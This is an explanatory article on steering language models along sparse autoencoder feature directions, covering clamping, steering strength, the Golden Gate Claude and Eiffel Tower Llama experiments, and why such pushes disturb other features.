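# Steering language models along sparse autoencoder directions, and its side effects compared with coarser interventions

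## What is steering with a sparse autoencoder, and what counts as coarse?

Steering a language model means changing what it writes by editing the numbers it computes as it produces each word, without changing the user's request or retraining the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits those numbers into a large set of features, many of which match a concept a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in some code, or flattery. Each feature has a direction, and adding that direction to the model's internal numbers tends to bring the concept into the output. If each direction represents only one concept, adding it should change one behaviour and leave the rest alone, whereas blunter methods disturb many others. Researchers have been testing since 2024 whether SAE steering is this precise.

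### Activations and the residual stream

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares such a vector to a longitude and latitude, except that it locates a point in an imaginary space of words, where "cat" lies close to "dog". Arithmetic works surprisingly well in this space. For example, subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Japan gives a vector for Tokyo.

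The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from a token's current vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes for a given token at a given layer.

The residual stream is the usual place to steer. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) note in *Steering LLMs?* that it is convenient because it forms a direct path from the model's input to its output. Whatever someone adds at one layer stays in the total that every later layer reads, unless a later layer cancels it. Information also flows from earlier tokens to later ones and never back, so an edit at one token can affect all the tokens after it.

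### More concepts than dimensions

Steering along a direction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the working assumption that a model stores a concept as a direction and the strength of that concept as the distance the activation extends along it. The activation for a passage about cooking in Paris would then be roughly the sum of a "cooking" direction and a "Paris" direction, each scaled by the strength of its concept.

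A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but language models seem to handle far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains how a network could do this. If the directions only have to be almost at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Features in superposition interfere with one another, so when one is active, those whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent most of the time, because two overlapping features are then seldom active together.

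Their smallest demonstration used five features of varying importance and only two dimensions. When the features were dense, the trained network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. With each feature absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) of its neighbour's value. The network needs a nonlinear step at the end to filter out this interference.

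Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which findings from these toy models carry over to real networks, and this is still in doubt. But the toy models explain both why someone would build an SAE and why steering with one might have unintended effects, since a push along one direction also changes the activation along neighbouring directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few active features out of a very large stock, one can try to undo the sum. An SAE does this in two steps:

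Encoder: z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Here x is the activation, and z is a much longer list of numbers, each recording how active one feature is. The decoder turns z into x̂, an approximation of x. W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. In the simplest version, the function σ is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A variant called JumpReLU sets values to zero if they are below a threshold that the SAE learns separately for each feature.

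The σ does real work. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the case of two sparse features stored in a single dimension. As the features get sparser, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear one leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. (Their "decoder" is whatever reads features back out of an activation, which in an SAE is the encoder's job.)

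Training adjusts the weights to reduce both the squared distance between x and x̂ and a sparsity penalty on z. Without the penalty, an SAE with far more features than dimensions could rebuild every activation from hundreds of thousands of small contributions, even if no single feature meant anything. The penalty pushes the SAE to represent each token's activation with a handful of features, which researchers hope will match the concepts present.

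Some SAEs are trained with a penalty on the number of active features (L0), and others with a penalty proportional to how active the features are (L1). The L1 penalty is known to make the SAE underestimate how active the features are. No one has a principled way to set the size of the penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it is unclear how to trade accuracy against sparsity, because the training formula doesn't measure whether a person can interpret the features, which is what they want.

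"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three SAEs trained on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The SAEs' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% uncaptured. In the largest SAE, roughly 65% of the features never activated across a sample of ten million tokens.

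Each feature has two vectors, a column of W_enc and a row of W_dec. Steering uses the row of W_dec, called the decoder direction. Jørgensen and Hansen explain that this is because the decoder generates, while the encoder only detects. A good detector has to avoid responding to anything that might be confused with its target, so its weights also reflect things other than the target.

A made-up case in two dimensions shows how much this matters. Let "bridge" have the direction (1, 0) and "river" the overlapping direction (0.6, 0.8). A detector that responds to bridge and is blind to river is (1, −0.75), since its product with the river direction comes to zero. Now add that detector to an activation as if it were the concept. In terms of the two concepts, bridge goes up by about 1.56 and river goes *down* by about 0.94. Adding (1, 0) instead raises bridge by exactly 1 and leaves river alone.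 (With more concepts than dimensions no push comes out this clean, but the reason to prefer the decoder direction stays the same.)

An SAE's features come without labels, so someone has to work out what each one stands for, usually by reading the passages that activate it most. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the inputs that activated it most strongly were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in images. Inputs that activated it more weakly included other bridges and tourist sights.

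A label of this kind describes when the feature is active, and Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can fit its label well without the network using it. They treat SAE features as estimates of the network's own features, which nobody knows directly. Steering is one way to check whether the network uses a feature, by changing the feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes with it.

### From dense vectors to Golden Gate Claude

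Researchers steered language models before they used SAEs to do it. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added vectors to the activations of models such as GPT-2 and OPT, and ran tests that included controlling sentiment and toxicity. Vectors of this type are computed directly from the activations, without an SAE. Usually, researchers run the model on two sets of prompts, one that shows the desired quality and one that lacks it, then average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The result is called a dense steering vector because nothing in the method limits it to a few features.

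Templeton and colleagues applied SAE steering to a large commercial model in May 2024. They *clamped* features, holding a chosen feature at a fixed value on every token and letting the rest of the model run on the altered activation. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum value in the SAE's training data, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for code errors at three times its maximum led the model to invent an error message for a correct program. When they clamped the same feature at minus five times its maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output that the program would have produced without it. When they turned up a feature for addition, the model reported that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returned 3.

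Templeton and colleagues also compared features with dense steering vectors in seven cases where steering with a feature had succeeded. They built each dense vector from the same one or two examples they had used to find the feature. The dense vectors worked about as well in two cases and failed to steer usefully in the other five. This is weak evidence, because the judgements were qualitative, they tuned the strengths by hand, and each dense vector was a difference of averages over only one or two examples. The researchers note that the dense method may do as well or better with more data.

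Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a version of the model, with the bridge feature turned up, that was available to the public online for 24 hours. When asked how to spend $10, its answer was to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge and pay the toll. Its love story was about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked for names for a pet pelican, the first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

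Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. That fits the edit, which changed one feature out of millions, but it is an odd description of the behaviour, because the model brought up the bridge in replies to most questions, whether or not it was relevant. A side effect is any change in behaviour or ability other than the intended one, so we have to state the intended change before we can count side effects. These mentions of the bridge would be a side effect if the goal was a model that knows more about bridges, but not if the goal was a funny demonstration.

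### Coarser ways of changing a model

A coarse intervention is one that touches many features at once. The main ones are these:

- A dense steering vector shifts the activation along a direction computed from raw activations, which may mix many features.
- Attention steering alters the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, either by changing how much weight different tokens get or by shifting what the mechanism outputs.
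- Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones that adjust them.
- Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and may change every weight in the model.

Dense vectors fit awkwardly in this list because they are geometrically the same kind of object as a decoder direction, a single vector added to the same stream. They count as coarser because a dense vector may combine hundreds of the SAE's features, while a decoder direction corresponds to a single feature by construction. So "coarse" is relative to the SAE's dictionary of features, and the label is only as well justified as the claim that those features are the right units.

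Prompting is the baseline for these methods. Telling the model to bring up baseball changes the activations it computes, but doesn't directly edit them or the weights. Shi and colleagues report that in a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, using a steering benchmark called AxBench, SAEs were not competitive with prompting, fine-tuning or difference-of-averages vectors. Jørgensen and Hansen later used human-tagged data to choose and label features, and came close to LoRA on the same benchmark but still fell short of prompting. They consider the comparison with prompting a little unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. They also call steering "an exercise in *controlled* damage".

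### Breadth and strength

Interventions differ in breadth and strength, which can vary separately. Breadth is the number of features an intervention changes. Strength is how far it moves the activation, measured by the length of the vector it adds. People conflate the two when they call an intervention heavy or light, surgical or crude.

Suppose one intervention raises a single feature by 10 units, and another raises a hundred features by 1 unit each. If the feature directions all have length one and are at right angles to each other, both interventions move the activation a distance of 10, because the square root of 100 is 10. They are equally strong, but the second is a hundred times broader. If the second did more harm, its breadth would be a plausible cause. But if the experimenter had also made the second twice as strong, the harm could have come from either its breadth or its strength.

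Steering a single feature can still disrupt the rest of the model's behaviour if the feature is pushed hard enough. Templeton and colleagues found that clamping one feature at around 100 times its observed maximum, in either direction, typically made the model produce nonsense, such as repeating the same token forever.

Even their milder settings were strong. To get interesting results, they usually had to set a feature outside the range it reached in the training data. They suspect this is because related features normally become active together, so a feature activated alone has to make up for the missing ones. If they are right, narrow interventions tend to need more strength, and a broader one might get the same effect with a smaller push on each feature.

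Steering can cause damage that is harder to spot than a model stuck on one token. Researchers look for it by running standard test sets with and without steering, often MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school to professional level. GSM8K tests multi-step reasoning with grade-school math word problems. TruthfulQA tests whether the model repeats false answers that many people believe.

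## How is a decoder direction added to a running model, and how strong must the push be?

Steering with an SAE feature means adding one vector to another, which takes about one line of code. Choosing how much to add is harder, because a small push often has no visible effect, a large one turns the output into gibberish, and the useful range between them can be narrow. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes current practice as ad hoc tuning.

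### The procedure

To steer a model with a feature, someone first needs an SAE trained on the activations of one of its layers. The steps are then:

1. Choose the layer and the feature.
2. Run the model on the text as far as that layer, which gives an activation for each token.
3. Encode each activation with the SAE to get the list of feature activations.
4. Edit the list by changing the number for the chosen feature.
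5. Decode the edited list back into a vector, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
6. Pass the result to the next layer in place of the original activation, and let the remaining layers run as usual until the model produces a token.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for the new token, and for each one after it.

Researchers usually pick a layer near the middle of the model. The common reason, given by Louapre (2025) in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, is that features there are more likely to stand for something abstract. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular input words, and features in late layers tend to become active when the model is about to write particular words. Researchers can find a feature by searching the labels on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts SAEs for open models and lets visitors try steering with them.

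Most experiments edit every token, in both the prompt and the reply. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, and Jørgensen and Hansen also included the marker that opens each text. *Steering Awareness* (2025) instead adds a dense vector only at the last token of the prompt, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Some newer methods edit only selected tokens to limit side effects.

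### Adding and clamping

Let h be the activation at the chosen layer (x in the SAE's formulas), d the feature's decoder direction, and z the feature's current activation. Additive steering is then:

h' = h + αd

The steering strength is α. If d has length one, α is the distance the activation moves. This method needs only d, so the SAE doesn't have to run.

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value c. To see what this does to the activation, start with the SAE's reconstruction of h, which is an offset plus the contribution of each active feature:

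ĥ = b_dec + zd + (contributions of the other features)

The reconstruction is never exact. What it misses is the error term, e = h − ĥ. Clamping replaces zd with cd and adds the error term back:

h' = b_dec + cd + (contributions of the other features) + e

Apart from cd, everything on the right was already part of h. The only difference between h' and h is that cd has taken the place of zd, so:

h' = h + (c − z)d

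Clamping a feature with activation z to a value c is additive steering with a strength of c − z, which changes from token to token. A sparse feature is inactive on most tokens, so z is 0 and clamping is the same as adding cd, where d is the decoder direction. Where the feature is already active, clamping adds less. If z is greater than c, clamping subtracts the direction, which weakens the concept where it was strongest.

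An example in three dimensions shows the difference. Let h = (3, 4, 0) and z = 1, and let d = (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one.

- Adding 2.5d means adding (1.5, 0, 2), which gives (4.5, 4, 2).
- Clamping to 2.5 means adding only 1.5d, or (0.9, 0, 1.2), because the feature is already at 1. This gives (3.9, 4, 1.2).
- On another token where z = 4, the same clamp adds −1.5d, so it pushes against the concept.

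People who clamp a feature to bring out a concept usually want to avoid the backwards push. In *AxBench* (2025), Wu and colleagues tried clamping only when z is below the target c, which amounts to adding max(c − z, 0)d. This did not significantly change how well steering worked, which makes sense if z seldom exceeds c. z will hardly ever exceed c when researchers set c to several times the feature's maximum in the training data, as Templeton and colleagues did.

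### What the error term protects

Someone could skip the last part of step 5 and pass on the SAE's edited reconstruction alone. The result would be:

h' = h + (c − z)d − e

This contains a second, unintended push, −e, on every token. Its size doesn't depend on how strongly one steers, so even setting the feature to the value it already has would change the model's behaviour.

Suppose in the example above the SAE reconstructs h as (3, 3, 0), so the error term is (0, 1, 0). Clamping to 2.5 without the error term gives (3.9, 3, 1.2). The second coordinate falls from 4 to 3, although d is zero there and adding a multiple of d should not change it.

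In a real model, the SAE's reconstruction error can change the activation a lot. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet could miss 35% of the variance. Because variance scales with the square of length, that corresponds to an error about 0.6 times as long as the activation's usual distance from its average, which is comparable to a deliberate steering push. Anyone who then tested the model's abilities would be measuring the damage from the SAE and from steering together, and might blame all of it on steering.

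Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the error shrinks as SAEs get wider but levels off above zero, a result discussed in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. Templeton and colleagues, Wu and colleagues, and Jørgensen and Hansen all avoid this problem by adding the error term back.

### Turning a feature down

The same formula can be used to suppress a concept, either by setting its feature to zero or by pushing it below zero. These two methods have quite different effects.

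Setting the feature to zero (c = 0) changes the activation by −zd, which subtracts the feature's contribution to the SAE's reconstruction. In the example, with z = 1, the activation goes from (3, 4, 0) to (2.4, 4, −0.8). This is one of the gentlest interventions, because the feature is inactive on most tokens and those tokens don't change.

But clamping may be too weak. Other features may carry parts of the same concept, and they stay active. The SAE may also underestimate how active the feature is, as SAEs with an L1 penalty tend to do. In that case, some of the concept ends up in the error term, which clamping adds back.

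Clamping the feature below zero is a stronger intervention than clamping it to zero. An SAE with a ReLU never produces a negative activation, but a researcher can set one by hand. Templeton and colleagues note that this adds a negative multiple of the feature's direction. With c = −2.5 and z = 1, the change in the example is −3.5d, which gives (0.9, 4, −2.8). On a token where the feature is inactive, the change is still −2.5d, so a negative clamp edits every token, including those unrelated to the concept.

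The meaning of a negative feature value is also less clear. No text makes the feature negative, so its label doesn't cover this case. Sometimes the effect looks like the opposite of the concept, as when the negative clamp on the code error feature led Claude 3 Sonnet to ignore a bug. When Templeton and colleagues also added an empty Python prompt at the end of the input, the model rewrote the program without the bug. They took this as a sign of a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs, but said the rewriting was sensitive to the details of the prompt.

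### Strength depends on the length of the activation

The effect of a given steering strength depends on the length of the activation. The activation (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so adding 2.5d, where d is the unit-length decoder direction, is a push of half that length and turns the activation by about 22 degrees. Adding 2.5d to (30, 40, 0), which points the same way but is ten times as long, turns it by less than 3 degrees.

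*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six steering methods by splitting each edit into a turn and a change of length. The angle matters because, for the concepts the paper covers, an activation's direction seems to carry most of the information that distinguishes text with the concept from text without it. Turning the activation a long way while keeping its length fixed could make the model's text much less fluent and harm its abilities. Methods that made the same turn but let the length grow a little often did less harm.

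Activations differ a lot in length. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), their length varies so much with depth and between model families that a single α would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adds that it grows with the size of the model. Both papers therefore state strength as a fraction of the activation's length:

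h' = h + r‖h‖d

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, d has length one, and r is the relative strength. When r is 0.5, the push is half as long as the activation in any model or layer. The first of these papers tests values of r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

Most papers don't do this, and their raw numbers can't be compared. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamp a feature in Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini to 10 and 12. Jørgensen and Hansen try clamp values from 100 to 575 in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The models, layers and SAEs are all different, so the larger values don't mean that Jørgensen and Hansen steer ten or fifty times harder.

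The length of d can also differ. *Steering Awareness* deliberately leaves its vectors at the length the averaging produced, so doubling that length has the same effect as doubling α.

Templeton and colleagues use another unit, the feature's maximum activation in the SAE's training data, and typically try values between −10 and 10. This makes it easy to see how far a feature is outside its normal range, but the same value can produce pushes of different sizes. If one feature has a maximum of 2 and another 20, clamping both to five times their maximum moves the activation by about 10 in the first case and 100 in the second.

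It's also unclear whether the same strength works for many features. Jørgensen and Hansen choose a strength for each feature separately because they don't expect one value to suit them all. However, Anthropic found a range of strengths that worked for all 29 features it tested in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre tried to find the right strength for a single feature in a detailed experiment published at Hugging Face in November 2025. He wanted to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge.

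He used Meta's 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and an SAE with 131,072 features trained on the residual stream after layer 15. Only one feature at that layer clearly represented the Eiffel Tower. It was active on about 0.007% of tokens, and its maximum activation in the training data was 4.77.

In trials on Neuronpedia, a steering strength that was too high for one prompt was about right for another. When asked who it was, the steered model claimed to be a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for ideas for starting a business, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

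Louapre took his main scores from AxBench. A second language model, GPT-OSS, gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for referring to the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction, and fluency. He combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero, so an answer can't score well if it mentions the tower but is nonsense, or if it is otherwise good but doesn't mention the tower.

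He also tracked three measures that were easier to compute: how improbable the answer was under the unsteered model, the share of three-word sequences that were repeats, and whether the word "Eiffel" appeared.

**The useful range.** He first tried additive steering at a range of strengths on 50 prompts. Below a strength of 5, the model behaved almost as if he hadn't steered it. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, and its fluency and instruction-following fell rather abruptly, with a threshold at around 7 to 9. Above that range, even the mentions of the tower declined, and the model wrote things like "E E E E E". (The model's tokenizer splits "Eiffel" into "E", "iff" and "el", so it seems to have got stuck on the first piece.)

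The best strength was 8.5, a little over half the typical activation length at layer 15, which is about 15. In Llama 3.1 8B, the typical length roughly equals the layer number, so a strength of 8.5 would be overwhelming at layer 3 and fairly mild at layer 27.

Even at the best setting, steering made the model less fluent and worse at following instructions. The average grades on the 50 prompts were about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1.0 for fluency, compared with roughly 0, 2 and 2 for an unsteered model. The arithmetic mean of the three grades is about 1.1 with steering and 1.3 without, so choosing the setting by that mean would lead to no steering at all. Louapre preferred the harmonic mean for this reason.

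He then ran the best setting on 400 other prompts and compared it with an unsteered model whose system prompt told it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The steered model's average grades were 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, compared with 1.55 for fluency for the prompted model. The overall scores were 0.44 for steering and 1.67 for prompting.

The figure of 0.44 is lower than the harmonic mean of those averages, about 1.0, because Louapre computed the harmonic mean for each answer and then averaged the results. An answer with a zero on any grade therefore scored zero overall, and many answers must have received at least one zero. Steering worked on some prompts and failed on others, as the two prompts on Neuronpedia had suggested, rather than typically producing a slightly clumsy answer with a reasonable mention of the tower.

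Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) report a similar result in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. Using open SAEs for Llama 3.1, they reproduced basic steering but found it fragile and sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context.

Louapre's best strength was about twice the feature's maximum. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic had clamped features at five to ten times their maximum, which would be roughly 25 to 50 for Louapre's feature. He found that anything above 20 nearly always produced gibberish, and he couldn't explain how Anthropic had avoided this at such high values.

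The results may differ partly because of the units. Louapre's feature had a maximum of about a third of the typical activation length, so a push of ten times that maximum would be more than three times the typical length. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature's maximum was only a twentieth of the typical length in Claude 3 Sonnet, ten times that maximum would be half the typical length, the same as Louapre's best setting. This is a guess, and a larger model might also withstand a stronger push.

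Louapre next clamped the feature to 8.5 instead of adding 8.5d. The model mentioned the tower more, and its other grades didn't drop. AxBench had found clamping less effective than adding on Google's Gemma models. Louapre suggests that the different results could be due to the model or the concept.

He offers two possible reasons for his result. Clamping might stop the feature from climbing too high when the model has already been writing about the tower, or it might counteract "suppressor" features that activate in response to the push.

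The formula h' = h + (c − z)d fits the first explanation better. Because z is never negative, clamping to 8.5 can't push harder than adding 8.5d. It pushes less only on the rare tokens where the feature is already active, by up to 4.77 at the feature's observed maximum. So any benefit should come from the weaker push on those tokens. This assumes that Louapre read z from the SAE's encoder. If the clamp instead used the activation's projection onto d, that value could be negative, and the push could then exceed 8.5d. Louapre says that the suppressor idea needs further investigation.

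He got a clearer gain in fluency without changing the steering. He lowered the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, and penalised words it had already used. This reduced the repetition, and the model still mentioned the tower. Wu and colleagues had decided against a repetition penalty in AxBench because it often doesn't match how people normally use a model.

Finally, Louapre tested whether activating several Eiffel Tower features together would bring out the concept with less damage than activating one. It should, if Templeton and colleagues were right to suspect that a single feature needs a strong push because the features that usually activate with it are missing.

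He found 19 features for the tower across seven layers and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. He then searched automatically for good strengths, first for two features and then for all eight. The overall score improved only marginally. Fluency and instruction-following went up, but the model mentioned the tower slightly less.

Louapre had expected more. He suggests that the features may be redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 were most active on several of the same passages, or that the search may have missed the best strengths because the scores were noisy. His test also doesn't settle the suspicion of Templeton and colleagues, which concerned features active together at the same layer, because he spread the features over four layers. Since the search could change every strength, the number of features and the size of the push varied at the same time.

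## Why does pushing along one direction disturb other features?

Louapre changed one feature out of 131,072, and his model still became less fluent and worse at following instructions. This happens partly because the directions in an SAE's dictionary are not at right angles to each other, so a push along one also moves the activation along others. That movement also affects later layers, and the effect is hard to predict because those layers are nonlinear. The dictionary also has faults that can put two concepts into one direction.

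### How a push spreads to neighbouring features

A later layer detects a feature by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the products. The weights form a vector called the feature's reading direction. If the reading direction and the decoder direction used for steering both have length one, a push of strength α changes this sum by α times the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

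Suppose someone pushes by 10 along a "bridge" direction, and a "river" feature in a later layer has a reading direction whose cosine with it is 0.3. The river reading rises by 3. If it started at 0 and the feature switches on at 2, the feature is now active in a text unrelated to rivers, and all later layers receive this false signal. A push of 5 would have raised the reading by only 1.5 and left the feature off.

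Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a general version for any feature j in a later layer:

Δu_j ≈ α ∇φ_j(h) · d

As before, h is the activation, d is the decoder direction and α is the steering strength. The function φ_j gives the later feature's activation for any h, and Δu_j is the change in that activation. The gradient ∇φ_j(h) points in the direction in which moving h raises feature j fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. It corresponds to the reading direction in the example. The formula is first-order, meaning it approximates the later layers as linear near h, so it is accurate only for small pushes.

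The formula depends on the other feature's reading direction, which can differ a lot from its decoder direction. The bridge detector (1, −0.75) from the earlier example does not respond to the river direction at all, although the two concepts overlap. But when there are more concepts than dimensions, every detector responds to at least one other concept. The angles between decoder directions are therefore a rough guide to how far a push will spread, and anyone with the SAE's weights can compute them.

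Some of these angles are far from 90 degrees. In the 2,304-dimensional activations of Google's Gemma 2 2B, two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 features at one layer of this model and found that the cosine with the nearest other decoder direction averaged 0.39 in an SAE with 16,384 features. Larger SAEs offer more specific concepts to steer with, but their directions are more crowded, and the average was 0.55 in an SAE with 65,536 features. A push of 10 along a typical feature in this sample therefore also moves the activation by about 4 along its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, and by more than 5 in the larger one.

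A stronger push also disturbs more features. Suppose every feature in a later layer switches on when its reading rises by 2. A push of 10 then activates all features whose cosine with the push is above 0.2, and a push of 20 activates all those above 0.1. Because small cosines are much more common than large ones, doubling the strength could far more than double the number of features activated. An experimenter can choose separately how many features to push and how hard at the steered layer, but a few layers later a strong push affects many features.

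Elhage and colleagues explain this kind of overlap by superposition, but Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed that account in an October 2026 post quoted on the blog thezvi. Cammarata argues that neurons which seem to respond to unrelated things mostly respond to one central concept and others related to it, and puts the share with one main job at roughly 90% in a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. The blogger considers the work solid but in some ways overstated. SAE directions overlap under either account, but if Cammarata is right, the features disturbed by a push may more often be related to its target.

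### Where the linear picture fails

Thresholds are the simplest problem for the first-order formula. If a feature is off, a small change in the activation leaves it off, so its gradient is zero and the formula gives no change at any strength. In the example, though, a push of 10 switched the river feature on. The calculation worked there because it used the reading before the threshold. Side effects can therefore appear suddenly as the strength increases, which might partly explain why Louapre's model lost fluency abruptly between strengths of 7 and 9.

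Normalisation spreads the effect even to directions at right angles to the push, so a dictionary of perfectly orthogonal directions would not prevent it. Before a layer uses the residual stream, it rescales a copy of it to a standard length. In the earlier example, adding 2.5d turned (3, 4, 0) into (4.5, 4, 2), which increased the length from 5 to about 6.3. Scaling the result back to length 5 reduces the second coordinate from 4 to about 3.2, although d is zero there. The push therefore makes everything else in the activation about a fifth weaker in the next layer's input. If the push is three times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, everything else shrinks to just under a third of its former size.

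Very strong pushes also take the activation outside the range that any text produces. Training only prepared the later layers for activations from real text, so there is little reason to expect them to handle others sensibly. Khan and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B at three layers with the same set of strengths. At layer 20 they discarded about 24% of the results because the output was only a few tokens long, repeated a single token, or was extremely improbable under the unsteered model. At layer 24 the output broke down so often that they left the layer out of their main analysis. They attribute this to the longer activation vectors at that layer, which they say made the same settings about 2.5 times as strong as at layer 22.

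Even for a moderate change, the gradient depends on h, so the same edit can have different effects in different texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For a feature active in many texts, they ran the model twice on each text, once with the feature and once with its activation set to zero, and recorded how removing the feature changed the logits, the scores the model gives to each possible next token. Both runs used the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error could not account for the difference.

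Removing a feature always moves the activation along that feature's decoder direction. If the later layers were linear, the logits would change in the same direction every time, by an amount proportional to the feature's activation. Hoang and colleagues tested whether the logits change this way, using up to 64 texts per feature in three kinds of SAE for Gemma 2 2B.

The researchers studied two groups of features. One group, "value-like" features, carries stable facts, in this case the country a city is in. Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data to analyse, only 25 changed the logits in one consistent direction. Depending on the SAE, another 14% to 36% had effects that stayed roughly within a small number of directions. Most of the others had effects that were diffuse or fitted none of the patterns tested for.

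"Pointer-like" features support an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word that followed it. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 of these features across four tasks and three SAEs, counting a feature once for each task it served, and found that only three had one consistent direction.

This result shows that we can't predict from a feature's label and decoder direction which words a change to it will favour in a new text. It doesn't show that nearly all features cause side effects, since a feature that helps the model copy should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The experiment also covers only one layer of one small model, and it removed features where they were already active. Steering usually adds a feature where it is inactive, often at many times its natural strength, and the effects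 could be even less consistent.

The same experiments also suggest that side effects can arise because some features serve several tasks. In one of the SAEs, four of the five features selected for copying were also among the nine selected for a task that required looking up a label given earlier in the prompt. When the researchers removed those nine features together, accuracy on the lookup task fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Pushing along the direction of a shared feature could therefore affect both copying and lookup, even if that direction overlapped with no other feature's.

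### Faults in the dictionary

An SAE can also mix concepts that the model represents separately. The explanation so far has assumed that each decoder direction represents one of the model's concepts.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with four invented features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the features were active independently of one another, an SAE with four entries learned each of them perfectly. The researchers then made feature 1 active only when feature 0 was also active. The SAE's entry for feature 0 now switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the entry for feature 1 combined both features.

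The sparsity penalty causes this. With the combined direction, the SAE can represent both features by activating one entry instead of two, and its reconstruction is just as accurate. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption because the specific feature has absorbed the general one. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting, so more training wouldn't remove it.

Steering along the combined direction pushes both features. If that direction has length one and contains the two features in equal parts, its cosine with each is about 0.71, so a push of 10 meant for feature 1 also adds about 7 units of feature 0. The model's own directions for the two features were at right angles, so all of this interference comes from the SAE.

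Chanin and colleagues found a real case at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to represent words that start with S, but on the word "short" it was inactive, and a feature for that specific word was active instead. The researchers had trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose weights give a direction for "starts with S". The "short" feature's cosine with that direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main S feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of the S direction.

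To check that the model used this contribution, they removed the "short" feature, and the model's preference for S as the word's first letter fell sharply. After they took the S direction out of the feature, removing the feature had no significant effect.

Absorption can therefore cause problems both when amplifying a feature and when suppressing one. Amplifying the "short" feature also adds a little of "starts with S", and setting the "starts with S" feature to zero leaves that concept in place on the word "short". Similarly, someone who suppressed a deception feature could miss the cases that a more specific feature had absorbed. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

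A related problem is feature splitting. A small SAE may have a single feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase and an uppercase L. They don't consider splitting a serious problem for interpretation, since the pieces are easy to recognise. In steering, however, one feature may cover only part of the intended concept. The other parts probably have similar directions, which could be one reason Khan and colleagues found closer neighbours in the larger SAE.

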